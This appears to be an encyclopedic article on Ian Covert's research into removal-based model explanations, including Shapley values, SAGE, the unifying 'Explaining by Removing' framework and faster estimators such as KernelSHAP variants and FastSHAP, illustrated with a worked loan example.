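# Ian Covert's work on removal-based explanations and Shapley values

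## Shapley values and SAGE, Covert's first global method (to 2020)

Feature attribution scores how much each feature, or input variable, influences a machine-learning model's behaviour. A feature might be a person's age or a patch of an image. In a small linear model, an analyst can read a feature's influence off its coefficient, but this isn't possible in a deep neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. Many attribution methods therefore treat the model as a black box. They withhold some features, measure how the model's output or accuracy changes, and turn those changes into scores. Ian Covert, a machine-learning researcher, has spent much of his career on this approach, which he and his co-authors call removal-based explanation.

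Covert did his PhD at the University of Washington under Su-In Lee. His thesis, *Transparent Machine Learning* (Covert, 2023), groups his early work into a framework for existing explanation methods, techniques for computing Shapley values faster, and feature selection with deep learning. According to his homepage, he also co-created a course on explainable AI at Washington in spring 2022. After his PhD, he took a postdoc at Stanford University with James Zou and Tatsunori Hashimoto. His homepage contains no statement of his views on AI risk or governance.

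A local explanation scores the features for one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation scores them for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Both start from a value function, which assigns a number to every subset of the features, such as the model's prediction or accuracy when it receives only those features. Game theorists call this kind of function a cooperative game, with players instead of features and profit instead of predictions. Most of this work is based on a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the players.

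### The Shapley value

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using two features, income and debt. The model predicts 0.20 with neither feature, 0.50 with income only, 0.30 with debt only, and 0.80 with both. Together the features raise the prediction by 0.60, but it is difficult to divide that amount between them because income adds 0.30 on its own and 0.50 when the model already has the debt figure.

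In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Here there are two orders. Income adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.50 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.40. Debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to the 0.60 to be explained.

For a set $D$ of $d$ features and a value function $v$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

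$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the subset $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all $d!$ feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The formula's standing comes from a uniqueness result. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, a lecture from their course, present it as the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

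- Efficiency: the scores sum to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two value functions together, each feature's score in the combined game is the sum of its two separate scores.

Covert states the last condition in a slightly stronger form, linearity, which also allows multiplication by constants. This form matters below because an average over a dataset is a linear combination. The four conditions determine the scores for a given value function but provide no basis for choosing one.

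### SHAP, and two ways to remove a feature

Covert started from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP made Shapley values popular in machine learning, though Covert and Lee trace earlier uses in the field back to 2001. SHAP is a local method. Its value function is the model's prediction for one input when some of that input's features are missing.

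Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so a removal method has to substitute values for the missing features. Conditional removal averages the model's output over values that are likely given the features kept, while marginal removal averages over values drawn without regard to those features. Chen (2022), in *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, a thesis from the same university, calls the resulting scores the two most common variants of Shapley attribution.

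Lundberg and Lee formulated SHAP with conditional removal, but the conditional distribution is hard to estimate. Marginal removal is easy because it only requires replacing the removed features with values from some rows of the dataset and averaging the predictions. However, the model sometimes receives combinations of values that never occur, such as Covert and Lee's example of a record that describes a person as both male and a housewife. The model wasn't trained on such records, so its output for them is close to arbitrary.

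### SAGE: importance as predictive power

SHAP users usually estimated a feature's global importance by averaging the absolute values of its local scores. This average measures how much the feature changes the model's predictions, regardless of whether it improves them. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) instead defined global importance directly, as the predictive power a feature contributes to the model. They named their method SAGE, for Shapley additive global importance.

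Let $f$ be the model, $X$ its features, $Y$ the outcome it predicts and $\ell$ a loss function, meaning a measure of error such as squared error. The restricted model $f_S$ is what remains of $f$ after conditional removal of every feature outside $S$:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

With no features at all, the restricted model always outputs the mean prediction. SAGE's value function is the reduction in expected loss relative to that baseline:

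$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing(X_\varnothing), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big].$$

A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game. By efficiency, the scores sum to the full model's improvement over the mean prediction. A negative score means that the feature makes the predictions worse on balance. Rescaling a feature in any reversible way does not change the scores, so gene counts and their logarithms receive the same scores.

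Covert and colleagues also showed how SAGE relates to older methods. They observed that many existing methods approximate the predictive power of a set of features by adding up one score per feature, and they called all such methods additive importance measures. In an ablation study, an analyst retrains the model without one feature and measures how much its performance drops. A permutation test avoids retraining by shuffling one feature's values in the data. Univariate predictors measure how well each feature predicts on its own. Ablation and permutation tests remove only one feature at a time, which can mislead. If two features carry identical information, removing either one does no harm, so an ablation study rates both as unimportant. Univariate predictors underrate features that are useful mainly in combination.

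The loan figures show the same failings. Leaving out one feature at a time credits income with 0.50 and debt with 0.30, a total of 0.80 when only 0.60 is available. Taking each feature alone credits them with 0.30 and 0.10, a total of only 0.40. With two features, each Shapley value is the average of that feature's two credits, which gives 0.40 for income and 0.20 for debt.

Among all scores that add up to the correct total, Shapley values are also the ones whose sums over subsets of features best fit the value function by weighted least squares. For the loan model, the Shapley values of 0.40 and 0.20 differ from the single-feature gains of 0.30 and 0.10 by 0.10 each, and no other division of 0.60 has a smaller squared error. Some error remains because income and debt reinforce each other, which one number per feature cannot represent.

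If the model is optimal, SAGE values describe the data as well as the model. Take classification with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The best possible model outputs the true probabilities $p(Y \mid X)$, and conditional removal turns it into $p(Y \mid X_S)$, which is the best possible model for the smaller set. Its expected loss is the entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X_S$. The value function therefore becomes

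$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S),$$

the mutual information between the outcome and the features in $S$. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ contributes $I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$, the information that $i$ supplies beyond what $S$ already provides, and the SAGE value is a weighted average of these terms over all subsets. It cannot be negative. An analogous result holds for squared error, with variance in place of entropy. Real models fall short of the optimum, so a low SAGE value may only mean that the model failed to learn from an informative feature.

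### Sampling, and when to stop

The exact formula requires a sum over $2^{d-1}$ subsets for each feature, which is already more than half a million at 20 features. Covert and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling. One pass of their algorithm goes like this:

1. Draw one labelled example from the dataset and one random order of the features.
2. Compute the loss of the mean prediction on that example.
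3. Reveal the example's features one at a time in the chosen order. After each step, fill the remaining gaps with sampled values several times over, average the model's predictions and compute the loss again.
4. Credit each feature with the drop in loss at its step.

The estimate for a feature is its average credit over $n$ passes. In a random order, the set of features ahead of feature $i$ is equally likely to have any size from 0 to $d-1$, and all sets of a given size are equally likely. These probabilities are the weights in Shapley's formula, so the average needs no further weighting.

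The variance of the estimates shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. While it runs, the algorithm also estimates $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of feature $i$'s credits across passes, which yields confidence intervals and a convergence test. Sampling stops when

$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\Big(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\Big),$$

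that is, when the largest standard error is a small fraction $t$, for example 0.01, of the spread between the highest and lowest scores. The test covers sampling noise only. A run can pass it with ease and still converge to the wrong numbers, if the values that fill the gaps come from the wrong distribution.

Because Shapley values are linear, a SAGE value equals the average, over the dataset, of the local SHAP values that explain the loss on each example. SAGE values can therefore also be computed by averaging local SHAP values, but Covert and colleagues found that this took two to four orders of magnitude more model evaluations, a factor that roughly matched the size of the dataset. The extra evaluations go into making each local explanation accurate before averaging. SAGE uses only one random order per example, and the errors average out. Covert and colleagues required every local explanation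 to meet the strict 1% convergence standard. They acknowledge that a looser standard would have favoured SHAP more, but argue that the barely converged scores would be useless as local explanations.

SAGE still requires a lot of computation. The experiments on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, used 128 background images to fill in removed pixels, so one pass over one image takes about 100,000 predictions. Much of Covert's later work went into faster estimators.

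### Experiments on five datasets

In the main experiment, Covert and colleagues tested whether the sum of a method's scores for a set of features predicts how well a model performs with only those features. For each dataset, they drew random feature subsets (5,000 for most datasets, 1,500 for MNIST), trained a new model on each subset, and correlated its performance with the sum of its features' scores. They explained gradient-boosted trees for the bank, bike and credit data, logistic regression for the breast cancer data, and a small neural network for MNIST.

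| Dataset | Features | Examples | SAGE | Permutation test | Univariate predictors | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 45,211 | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9666 | 0.9779 |
| Bike demand | 12 | 10,886 | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9587 | 0.9651 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 1,000 | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.9542 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 556 | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8718 | −0.0371 |
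| MNIST | 784 | 70,000 | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4865 | −0.4536 |

SAGE has the highest correlation on three datasets. Permutation tests slightly outperform it on the credit data, as do univariate predictors on the breast cancer data. SAGE's margins over permutation tests are at most 0.003, and the correlations have no error bars. On this evidence, a user with a dozen features loses little by running the permutation test, which takes much less computation. Only ablation clearly fails, and it does so where there are many features or few examples. On MNIST no method's correlation reaches 0.5, so even the best additive scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in performance between subsets of pixels.

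A second test on MNIST separates the methods more clearly. Covert and colleagues retrained classifiers on only the 10 to 50 pixels that each method ranked highest, and then on those it ranked lowest. SAGE's top pixels gave the most accurate classifiers. Univariate predictors were best at finding useless pixels, and SAGE also did well. Most other methods put informative pixels at the bottom of their rankings.

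The breast cancer model classified tumours into four subtypes from the activity of 50 genes. SAGE gave its highest score to BCL11A, a gene with a known link to an aggressive form of the disease, and BRCA1 and BRCA2 also ranked high. This is reassuring, but it is more a plausibility check than a discovery, because Covert and colleagues had chosen a small set of the genes for their known breast cancer associations and the rest at random.

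Covert and colleagues used the bank data to test whether SAGE could identify faulty features. They took a model with a cross-entropy loss of 0.204 on validation data and corrupted one feature at a time in the test data. Shifting the month by one raised the loss to 0.300, and the SAGE value for month dropped well below its validation level. Recording call duration in seconds instead of minutes raised the loss to 0.870, far worse than the 0.361 that comes from always predicting the base rate, and the SAGE value for call duration revealed the error. The rise in loss alone would show that something was wrong, but not which feature was responsible. The method needs labelled data from the period when the fault occurred, because the loss can't be calculated without the true outcomes. Each trial also had only one corrupted feature, which is the easiest case.

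### Conditional in theory, marginal in practice

SAGE's definition and its link to mutual information assume conditional removal, but the experiments all used marginal removal. Covert and colleagues called marginal sampling an approximation, said it undesirably breaks the links between features, and encouraged work that would make it unnecessary. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *SAGE* code page still uses marginal removal in its starter example. It describes the conditional version as challenging to implement and offers several approximations to it.

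The proof that the estimates converge to the true SAGE values holds only for samples from the correct conditional distribution. With marginal samples, the algorithm converges to the Shapley values of a different game. The total stays the same, because the two games agree when the model has all of its features or none, but the division among features can differ greatly. Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. Conditional removal splits the credit evenly, since either feature reveals the other, while marginal removal gives all of it to the first. The scores also lose their link to mutual information, so those reported for pixels and genes would not estimate information content even if the model were optimal.

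Some researchers prefer the marginal result because they think a feature the model ignores should score zero, and the dispute has continued since. However, Covert and colleagues point out that under marginal removal, a sensitive attribute such as race can score zero even though the model depends on a correlated feature such as zip code. In their broader impact statement, they warn that people could use explanation tools of any kind to mislead others or to win approval for bad practices.

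## "Explaining by Removing": one framework for 26 methods (2020 to 2021)

The choice between conditional and marginal removal is only one of the decisions behind a removal-based explanation. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Removal-based explanations*, another lecture from their course, show this with two methods that look unrelated. Permutation tests, which came from work on random forests, score features over a whole dataset. Occlusion, which came from work on image classifiers, sets part of one image to zero and measures how the prediction changes. Both methods corrupt an input, measure how some quantity changes and attribute the change to the corrupted feature.

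Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, extended this observation to 26 published methods. They argue that three choices specify each one:

- Removal: what the model receives in place of the missing features.
- Behaviour: which quantity the method tracks as features go missing, such as one prediction or the loss over a dataset. This choice fixes the value function.
- Summary: how the method condenses the value function, which has $2^d$ entries, into something a person can read.

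The choices are independent, so any removal rule can go with any behaviour and any summary. For example, LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, hides random groups of features many times and fits a simple additive model to the resulting predictions. RISE, from 2018, hides random sets of pixels and scores each pixel by the average prediction when that pixel is visible.

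| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Conditional by definition, usually marginal in practice | One prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME | Default values (images) or random replacements (tables) | One prediction | Additive model |
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove one feature |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Loss over the dataset | Remove one feature |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Mean when included |
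| SAGE | Conditional by definition | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |

As defined, SHAP and SAGE differ only in the model behaviour they explain, and occlusion and RISE differ only in how they summarise each feature's influence. A shorter first version of the paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), was blunter. It acknowledged that such close relationships might raise questions about the novelty of recent methods, and it called every unused combination of choices a viable new method.

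The framework fits some of the 26 methods imperfectly. Two of them blur the removed pixels, which leaves large shapes, such as a mountain, recognizable. LIME for tabular data draws a replacement that depends on the original value. By the paper's own definition, neither approach fully removes a feature. L2X and REAL-X make the same three choices but produce different explanations because they train their models differently. The three choices therefore describe what a method is meant to compute, which may differ from what its software computes. Methods based on gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, fall outside the framework.

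Because the methods share a common form, one proof can cover many of them. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) used this form to derive upper limits on how much attribution scores can change when someone perturbs the input or the model. Their experiments also showed that the scores become more robust if the model's output changes less abruptly with its input.

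### Five summaries of one loan

The effect of the summary is easiest to see when the other two choices are fixed. The loan model predicts 0.20 with no features, 0.50 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone and 0.80 with both.

| Summary | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Add one feature | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean when included | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
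| Banzhaf value | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Income alone adds 0.30 and debt alone adds 0.10, which leaves 0.20 that appears only when the model has both. Adding each feature on its own credits this interaction to neither feature. Removing each on its own credits all of it to both, and the Shapley value splits it equally. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues call the three kinds of credit pure, full and partial effects, respectively. They extended Covert's framework to groups of features and to interactions.

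*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to explain why methods disagree. Two methods that explain the same model behaviour can differ only in how they remove features and how they treat interactions. GRANITE divides the data into regions where these differences are smaller. For example, suppose a model computes $3x_1x_2$, and $x_2$ is equally often $1$ and $-1$. Across all the data, the pure effect of $x_1$, which excludes interactions, averages to zero, while its full effect, which includes them, is $3x_1x_2$. In the region where $x_2 = 1$, both effects are $3x_1$.

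Unlike the other summaries, RISE's measures the average prediction when a feature is included, rather than how much the feature changes the prediction. Income is present in two of the four subsets, with predictions of 0.50 and 0.80, so it scores 0.65. A third feature that the model ignored would still score 0.45, the average of all four predictions. The Banzhaf value, which originated as a measure of voting power, corrects this by subtracting the average prediction when the feature is absent. For income that average is 0.25, which gives a Banzhaf value of 0.40.

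The Banzhaf value is the average of a feature's marginal contributions over all subsets of the other features, with each subset weighted equally. With two features it always equals the Shapley value, but with three it can differ. Suppose a prediction rises by 0.60 only when the model has all three features. Adding a feature then changes the prediction for only one of the four subsets of the other two, so each feature's Banzhaf value is 0.15 and the three values sum to 0.45. The Shapley value instead averages over the orders in which the features can be added. The last feature added contributes the whole 0.60, and each feature is last in a third of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 0.20.

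Shapley values sum to the total in every game, a property called efficiency. Within any ordering, the gains lead step by step from the empty set to the full set, so they sum to the total, and so does their average over orderings. Single removal, single addition and the Banzhaf value also satisfy the symmetry, dummy and additivity conditions, so only efficiency sets the Shapley value apart from them. The Banzhaf value has the advantage that merging two features preserves their combined value. Merging two of the three features gives a Banzhaf value of 0.30, exactly the sum of their separate values. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 0.30, but the separate values sum to 0.40. Covert and colleagues accept that the better property may depend on the use.

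Some of the 26 methods return a short list of important features instead of scores, and the list can depend heavily on the settings. If the loan officer asks for the best single feature, the answer is income. If she instead subtracts a penalty from the prediction for each feature on the list, the best list contains both income and debt when the penalty is below 0.30 and neither when it is above. Income alone is never the best list under this penalty, because income raises the prediction by 0.30 and adding debt raises it by another 0.30.

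### LIME's regression contains the others

LIME's summary looks different from these averages because it comes from a regression. Leaving aside sampling error, LIME chooses an intercept $b_0$ and one coefficient $b_i$ per feature to minimize

$$\Omega(b_1,\dots,b_d) + \sum_{S \subseteq D} \pi(S)\,\Big[v(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Big]^2,$$

where $\pi(S)$ is the weight on subset $S$ and $\Omega$ is an optional penalty on the coefficients. The coefficients are the scores. Without the penalty, the choice of weights reproduces four of the five summaries:

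- Equal weight on the full set and the sets that lack one feature, and none elsewhere, gives the single-removal scores.
- Equal weight on the empty set and the single features, and none elsewhere, gives the single-addition scores.
- Equal weight on all subsets gives the Banzhaf values.
- The weights below give the Shapley values.

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

This last formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the fitted model must match both exactly. This constraint is equivalent to the efficiency condition. For the loan, a fit with equal weights misses all four predictions by 0.05, including the prediction with both features, which it puts at 0.75. A fit with Shapley's weights is exact for no features and for both features, but has larger errors for the single features.

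Game theorists had proved the Banzhaf and Shapley results decades earlier, and Lundberg and Lee had already linked LIME to the Shapley value. The other connections to LIME were new. They describe what LIME can compute, but a typical run returns something different because users often keep a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

### The one removal rule that obeys probability

All of these summaries take the value function as given. The paper's central theoretical result concerns the earlier step, in which the analyst decides what a model should output when it receives only part of its input.

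Suppose that 40% of the people with our applicant's income have low debt, as she does, and that the model gives them a 0.80 chance of repaying. It gives the other 60% a 0.30 chance. To be consistent with these predictions, the chance for someone known only to have this income must be $0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.50$. If only 20% of all applicants have low debt, marginal removal instead gives $0.2 \times 0.80 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.40$.

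The general argument takes the same steps. Let $q(X)$ be a distribution over inputs, and read the model's output $f(x)$ as its estimate of the probability $q(y \mid x)$. Write $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. The rules for adding and conditioning probabilities then give

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\,q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

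The right-hand side is conditional removal. Proposition 6 shows that this is the only consistent extension for classifiers, and Proposition 7 shows the same for regression models, which estimate an expected value. The proofs also show that hiding features in two stages gives the same output as hiding them all at once.

The result depends on the choice of $q$. Setting missing features to fixed default values is also consistent, but with a distribution in which the features always take those values. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution the natural choice for $q$, which is sensible, but the theorem does not require it. The propositions also assume that a partial prediction should estimate the outcome. An analyst who only wants to know how the model computes its output can reject that assumption, and the paper suggests other removal rules for that purpose.

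### Surrogate models

Conditional removal still needs a distribution that nobody has. A surrogate model avoids estimating it. The analyst trains a second model $g$ as follows:

1. Draw an input $x$ from the dataset and record the original model's prediction $f(x)$.
2. Draw a random subset $S$ without looking at $x$, and hide the other features.
3. Give $g$ the visible values along with markers that show which features are missing.
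4. Adjust $g$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and $f(x)$.

Once debts are hidden, $g$ receives the same input for everyone with the same income, so it must make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the original predictions for those people, which is 0.50 in the loan example. Conditional removal produces this same average. The same holds for classifiers with a cross-entropy loss.

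Step 2 matters because a subset chosen with knowledge of the input can leak information about the hidden values. L2X has this flaw, and REAL-X corrects it. The paper's procedure also draws each subset's size uniformly before picking the features, because if each feature had an even chance of being hidden, nearly all subsets drawn from a large feature set would contain about half the features.

An analyst can list every subset of three features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, describe turning each example into six training rows, one for every subset except the empty and full sets. Ten features would require 1,022 rows per example, so larger problems need random sampling.

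The alternative is to train a separate model for each subset. Each model has an easier task, but the number of models doubles with every added feature. Olsen and Christensen report that separate models did best quite consistently in an earlier comparison. They also found a way to reduce the computation with TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets that takes a new dataset as context and makes predictions without retraining. In most of their tests it gave the most accurate conditional Shapley values, and in the rest it was only slightly less accurate. They only tested problems small enough to evaluate every subset, so surrogates remain useful when there are many features.

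Both routes aim to avoid the error that marginal removal introduces. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that treating dependent features as independent biases the estimates. Chen considers surrogates among the more promising approaches, but notes that the scores then depend on the second model's design and training.

### What the scores mean if the model is optimal

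SAGE is linked to mutual information when the model is optimal and removal is conditional, and other methods have similar links under the same conditions. A method that tracks a prediction then measures the outcome's true probability given the visible features. A method that tracks the loss on one labelled example measures pointwise mutual information, which is how much less surprising the outcome becomes once those features are known.

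Suppose that the loan model is optimal and the applicant did repay. Knowing both features raises the probability of repayment from 0.20 to 0.80, a factor of four, or two bits of information. Income alone supplies $\log_2(0.50/0.20) = 1.32$ bits and debt alone 0.58, and the Shapley values are 1.37 bits for income and 0.63 for debt. The interaction accounts for less than a twentieth of the information, but it made up a third of the rise in probability for the same model and applicant. Two explanations may therefore differ on how strongly features interact only because they use different scales.

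Real models are not optimal, so these interpretations are approximations. For regression models, the information-theoretic version also assumes that the outcomes follow normal distributions. Without that assumption, the quantities are squared errors and explained variances.

### Mill's method of difference

Covert and colleagues also give a psychological reason why so many researchers arrived at feature removal. John Stuart Mill's method of difference identifies a cause by comparing a case in which a factor is present with an otherwise identical case in which it is absent. In the mental version, which psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, a person imagines that an event did not happen and asks whether the outcome would change. When people imagine a story going differently, they also tend to replace its surprising parts with something more likely, which the paper compares to conditional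 removal. This analogy provides little evidence for conditional removal, since the authors did not test it on people and describe their review of the psychology as far from comprehensive.

### Testing 80 combinations

To see how much the choices matter in practice, Covert and colleagues built 80 methods, 68 of them new, by combining five summaries with five or six removal rules on three datasets. They tracked a different behaviour on each dataset. They tested 30 combinations on census data and 25 each on images of digits and breast cancer genes.

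The census model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Because it used only 12 features, the researchers could train a separate model for each of the 4,096 subsets and use the resulting scores as a reference. They compared the other removal rules with this reference on 256 people. On average, the surrogate's scores came closest by both correlation and squared error, but it also had more outliers and occasionally made large errors. Such errors matter for local explanations because a user may see only the one bad case. Default values and uniform sampling usually gave very different scores from the reference.

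Marginal removal was sometimes competitive. It also gave almost the same scores as a cruder rule that samples each missing feature independently, which suggests that the features depended on one another only weakly or that the model did not use the dependence. The census data were therefore a weak test of the difference between conditional and marginal removal. The reference was a proxy for conditional removal, because separately trained models reproduce it exactly only if every model is optimal.

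Among the summary techniques, the mean when included gave scores far from the others, as its definition would suggest. Shapley scores were fairly close to Banzhaf, single-removal and single-addition scores.

The breast cancer experiment tested whether the scores were useful for choosing features. The model classified the tumours of 510 patients into subtypes from the activity of 100 genes. The researchers ranked the genes with each method, trained new models on the top gene, the top two and so on up to 20, and averaged the losses. The surrogate with Shapley values did best overall. This combination is roughly SAGE as defined, with conditional removal, whereas the original SAGE experiments had used marginal sampling. The mean when included performed comparably well, while adding one gene at a time did poorly, possibly because it misses interactions.

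The experiment supports SAGE as a tool for finding informative genes, but the conditions were favourable. Retraining on the selected genes tests how much information they carry about the outcome, which is what conditional removal aims to measure. The researchers also drew ten random sets from 17,814 genes and kept the set that predicted best, to make sure that enough relevant genes were present.

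### The case for Shapley values, and its price

Covert and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value gives the most complete summary of how a model works. It divides the total among the features and accounts for each feature's effect in every combination. Removing one feature at a time can overlook a whole group of correlated features, and feature selection methods may keep one feature from such a group and drop the rest.

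Removing features one at a time requires evaluating the model on only about one subset per feature, while an exact Shapley value requires all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. Sampling helps, but "Explaining by Removing" acknowledges that even the fast approximations are considerably slower than the fastest removal-based methods. It predicts that more researchers will train networks to produce explanations directly.

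The explanations can also be hard for people to use. Covert and colleagues cite one study in which people who saw SHAP charts were less likely to understand them, and had to think harder, than people who saw simpler explanations. In another study, longer explanations took more time and effort and sometimes kept people from reaching the right conclusion. Covert and colleagues suggest that a short list of the most informative features may be more useful to a nontechnical user than a full set of scores.

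## Making Shapley values cheaper, for features and for training data (2020 to 2025)

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. An image divided into 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ subsets, so practical methods use only a small sample. From 2021 onwards, Covert looked for ways to get more accuracy from each model evaluation.

### KernelSHAP and its errors

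KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published along with SHAP in 2017, relies on the regression whose coefficients equal the Shapley values. Instead of using every subset, it draws $n$ subsets $S_1,\dots,S_n$ with probabilities proportional to the regression weights. It then chooses the scores $\beta_i$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[v(S_j) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S_j}\beta_i\Big]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in D}\beta_i = v(D) - v(\varnothing).$$

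The constraint replaces the infinite weights on the empty and full sets.

KernelSHAP users had no guidance on how many subsets to sample, and some researchers doubted that its estimates were unbiased. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied its error by building a second version that is provably unbiased. The solution to KernelSHAP's regression depends on two averages over subsets. The new version computes one of them exactly, without running the model, because that average depends only on how often features appear together.

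On four datasets, the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error. One reason is that when features don't interact, the original recovers the exact values once it has enough subsets to determine the coefficients, while the unbiased version still has sampling noise. The original also had negligible bias, so Covert and Lee recommended continuing to use it.

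Their most useful addition was paired sampling, in which the algorithm evaluates each subset it draws and also the complement, which contains all the other features. In the loan example, only the two single-feature subsets are left to sample. If KernelSHAP draws only the subset containing income, it scores income at 0.30, and the constraint leaves 0.30 for debt. If it also evaluates the subset containing debt, it gets the correct scores of 0.40 for income and 0.20 for debt. On the four datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, with an average of about nine.

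Covert and Lee also gave KernelSHAP confidence intervals and the same stopping rule as SAGE. Because the variance again shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the algorithm can forecast how many samples it will need. For the original KernelSHAP, this rate was observed in experiments but not proved.

### Leverage SHAP: an estimator with a guarantee

Users had no bound on the error of the estimates for a fixed number of evaluations until Musco and Witter (2024) proved one for a modified algorithm, Leverage SHAP, in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. In a regression, the leverage of a data point measures how strongly it can pull the fitted line towards itself. They showed that the leverage of a subset $S$ in the Shapley regression is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. To sample by leverage, the algorithm picks a size from 1 to $d-1$ with equal probability and then a random subset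 of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets more often than Leverage SHAP does.

With a number of evaluations on the order of $d\log d + d/\epsilon$, the estimates $\tilde\phi$ satisfy, with 99% probability,

$$\|\tilde\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

as Musco and Witter put it in their slides for the 2025 ICLR conference. The number $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive fit misses the value function. The guarantee is therefore weaker when features interact strongly, and a user doesn't know $\gamma$ in advance. In the experiments, every regression-based estimator became less accurate as $\gamma$ grew.

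Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets with 4 to 101 features, using tree models because their exact Shapley values are quick to compute. On average, its error was about half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software. With 101 features and about 1,000 evaluations, the mean relative squared error was 0.014 for Leverage SHAP, 0.023 for the optimized KernelSHAP and 0.118 for the plain version. Leverage SHAP also uses paired sampling, which by itself reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more. The guarantee is no longer unique to Leverage SHAP, since Tyler Chen and colleagues proved similar ones for KernelSHAP in 2025.

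### FastSHAP: a network that predicts the scores

All these estimators start from scratch for each new input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, with Covert as a joint first author, instead trained one network, the explainer, to output the scores for any input. This is amortization: the user pays a large cost once, and each explanation afterwards is nearly free. The obvious way to train such a network would need a large collection of correct Shapley values, which is exactly what nobody can afford. FastSHAP avoids this as follows:

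1. Train a surrogate model that can make predictions when some features are hidden.
2. Draw an input $x$, a class $y$ and a random subset $S$, using KernelSHAP's probabilities for the subset.
3. Run the explainer on the whole input to get one score $\phi_i(x,y)$ per feature.
4. Add the same amount to every score so that they sum to $v_{xy}(D) - v_{xy}(\varnothing)$.
5. Add up the scores of the features in $S$, compare the sum with the surrogate's actual change in prediction, and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference.

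Training repeats steps 2 to 5 and so minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(v_{xy}(S) - v_{xy}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

For any single input, this is the regression that KernelSHAP solves, and its solution is the Shapley values. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data would therefore learn to output them exactly, even though no training step computes them.

The correction in step 4 cannot increase the total squared error of the scores. Suppose the explainer gives income 0.45 and debt 0.05. These sum to 0.50 instead of 0.60, so each score rises by 0.05, to 0.50 and 0.10. Both are still wrong, but the total squared error falls from 0.025 to 0.020.

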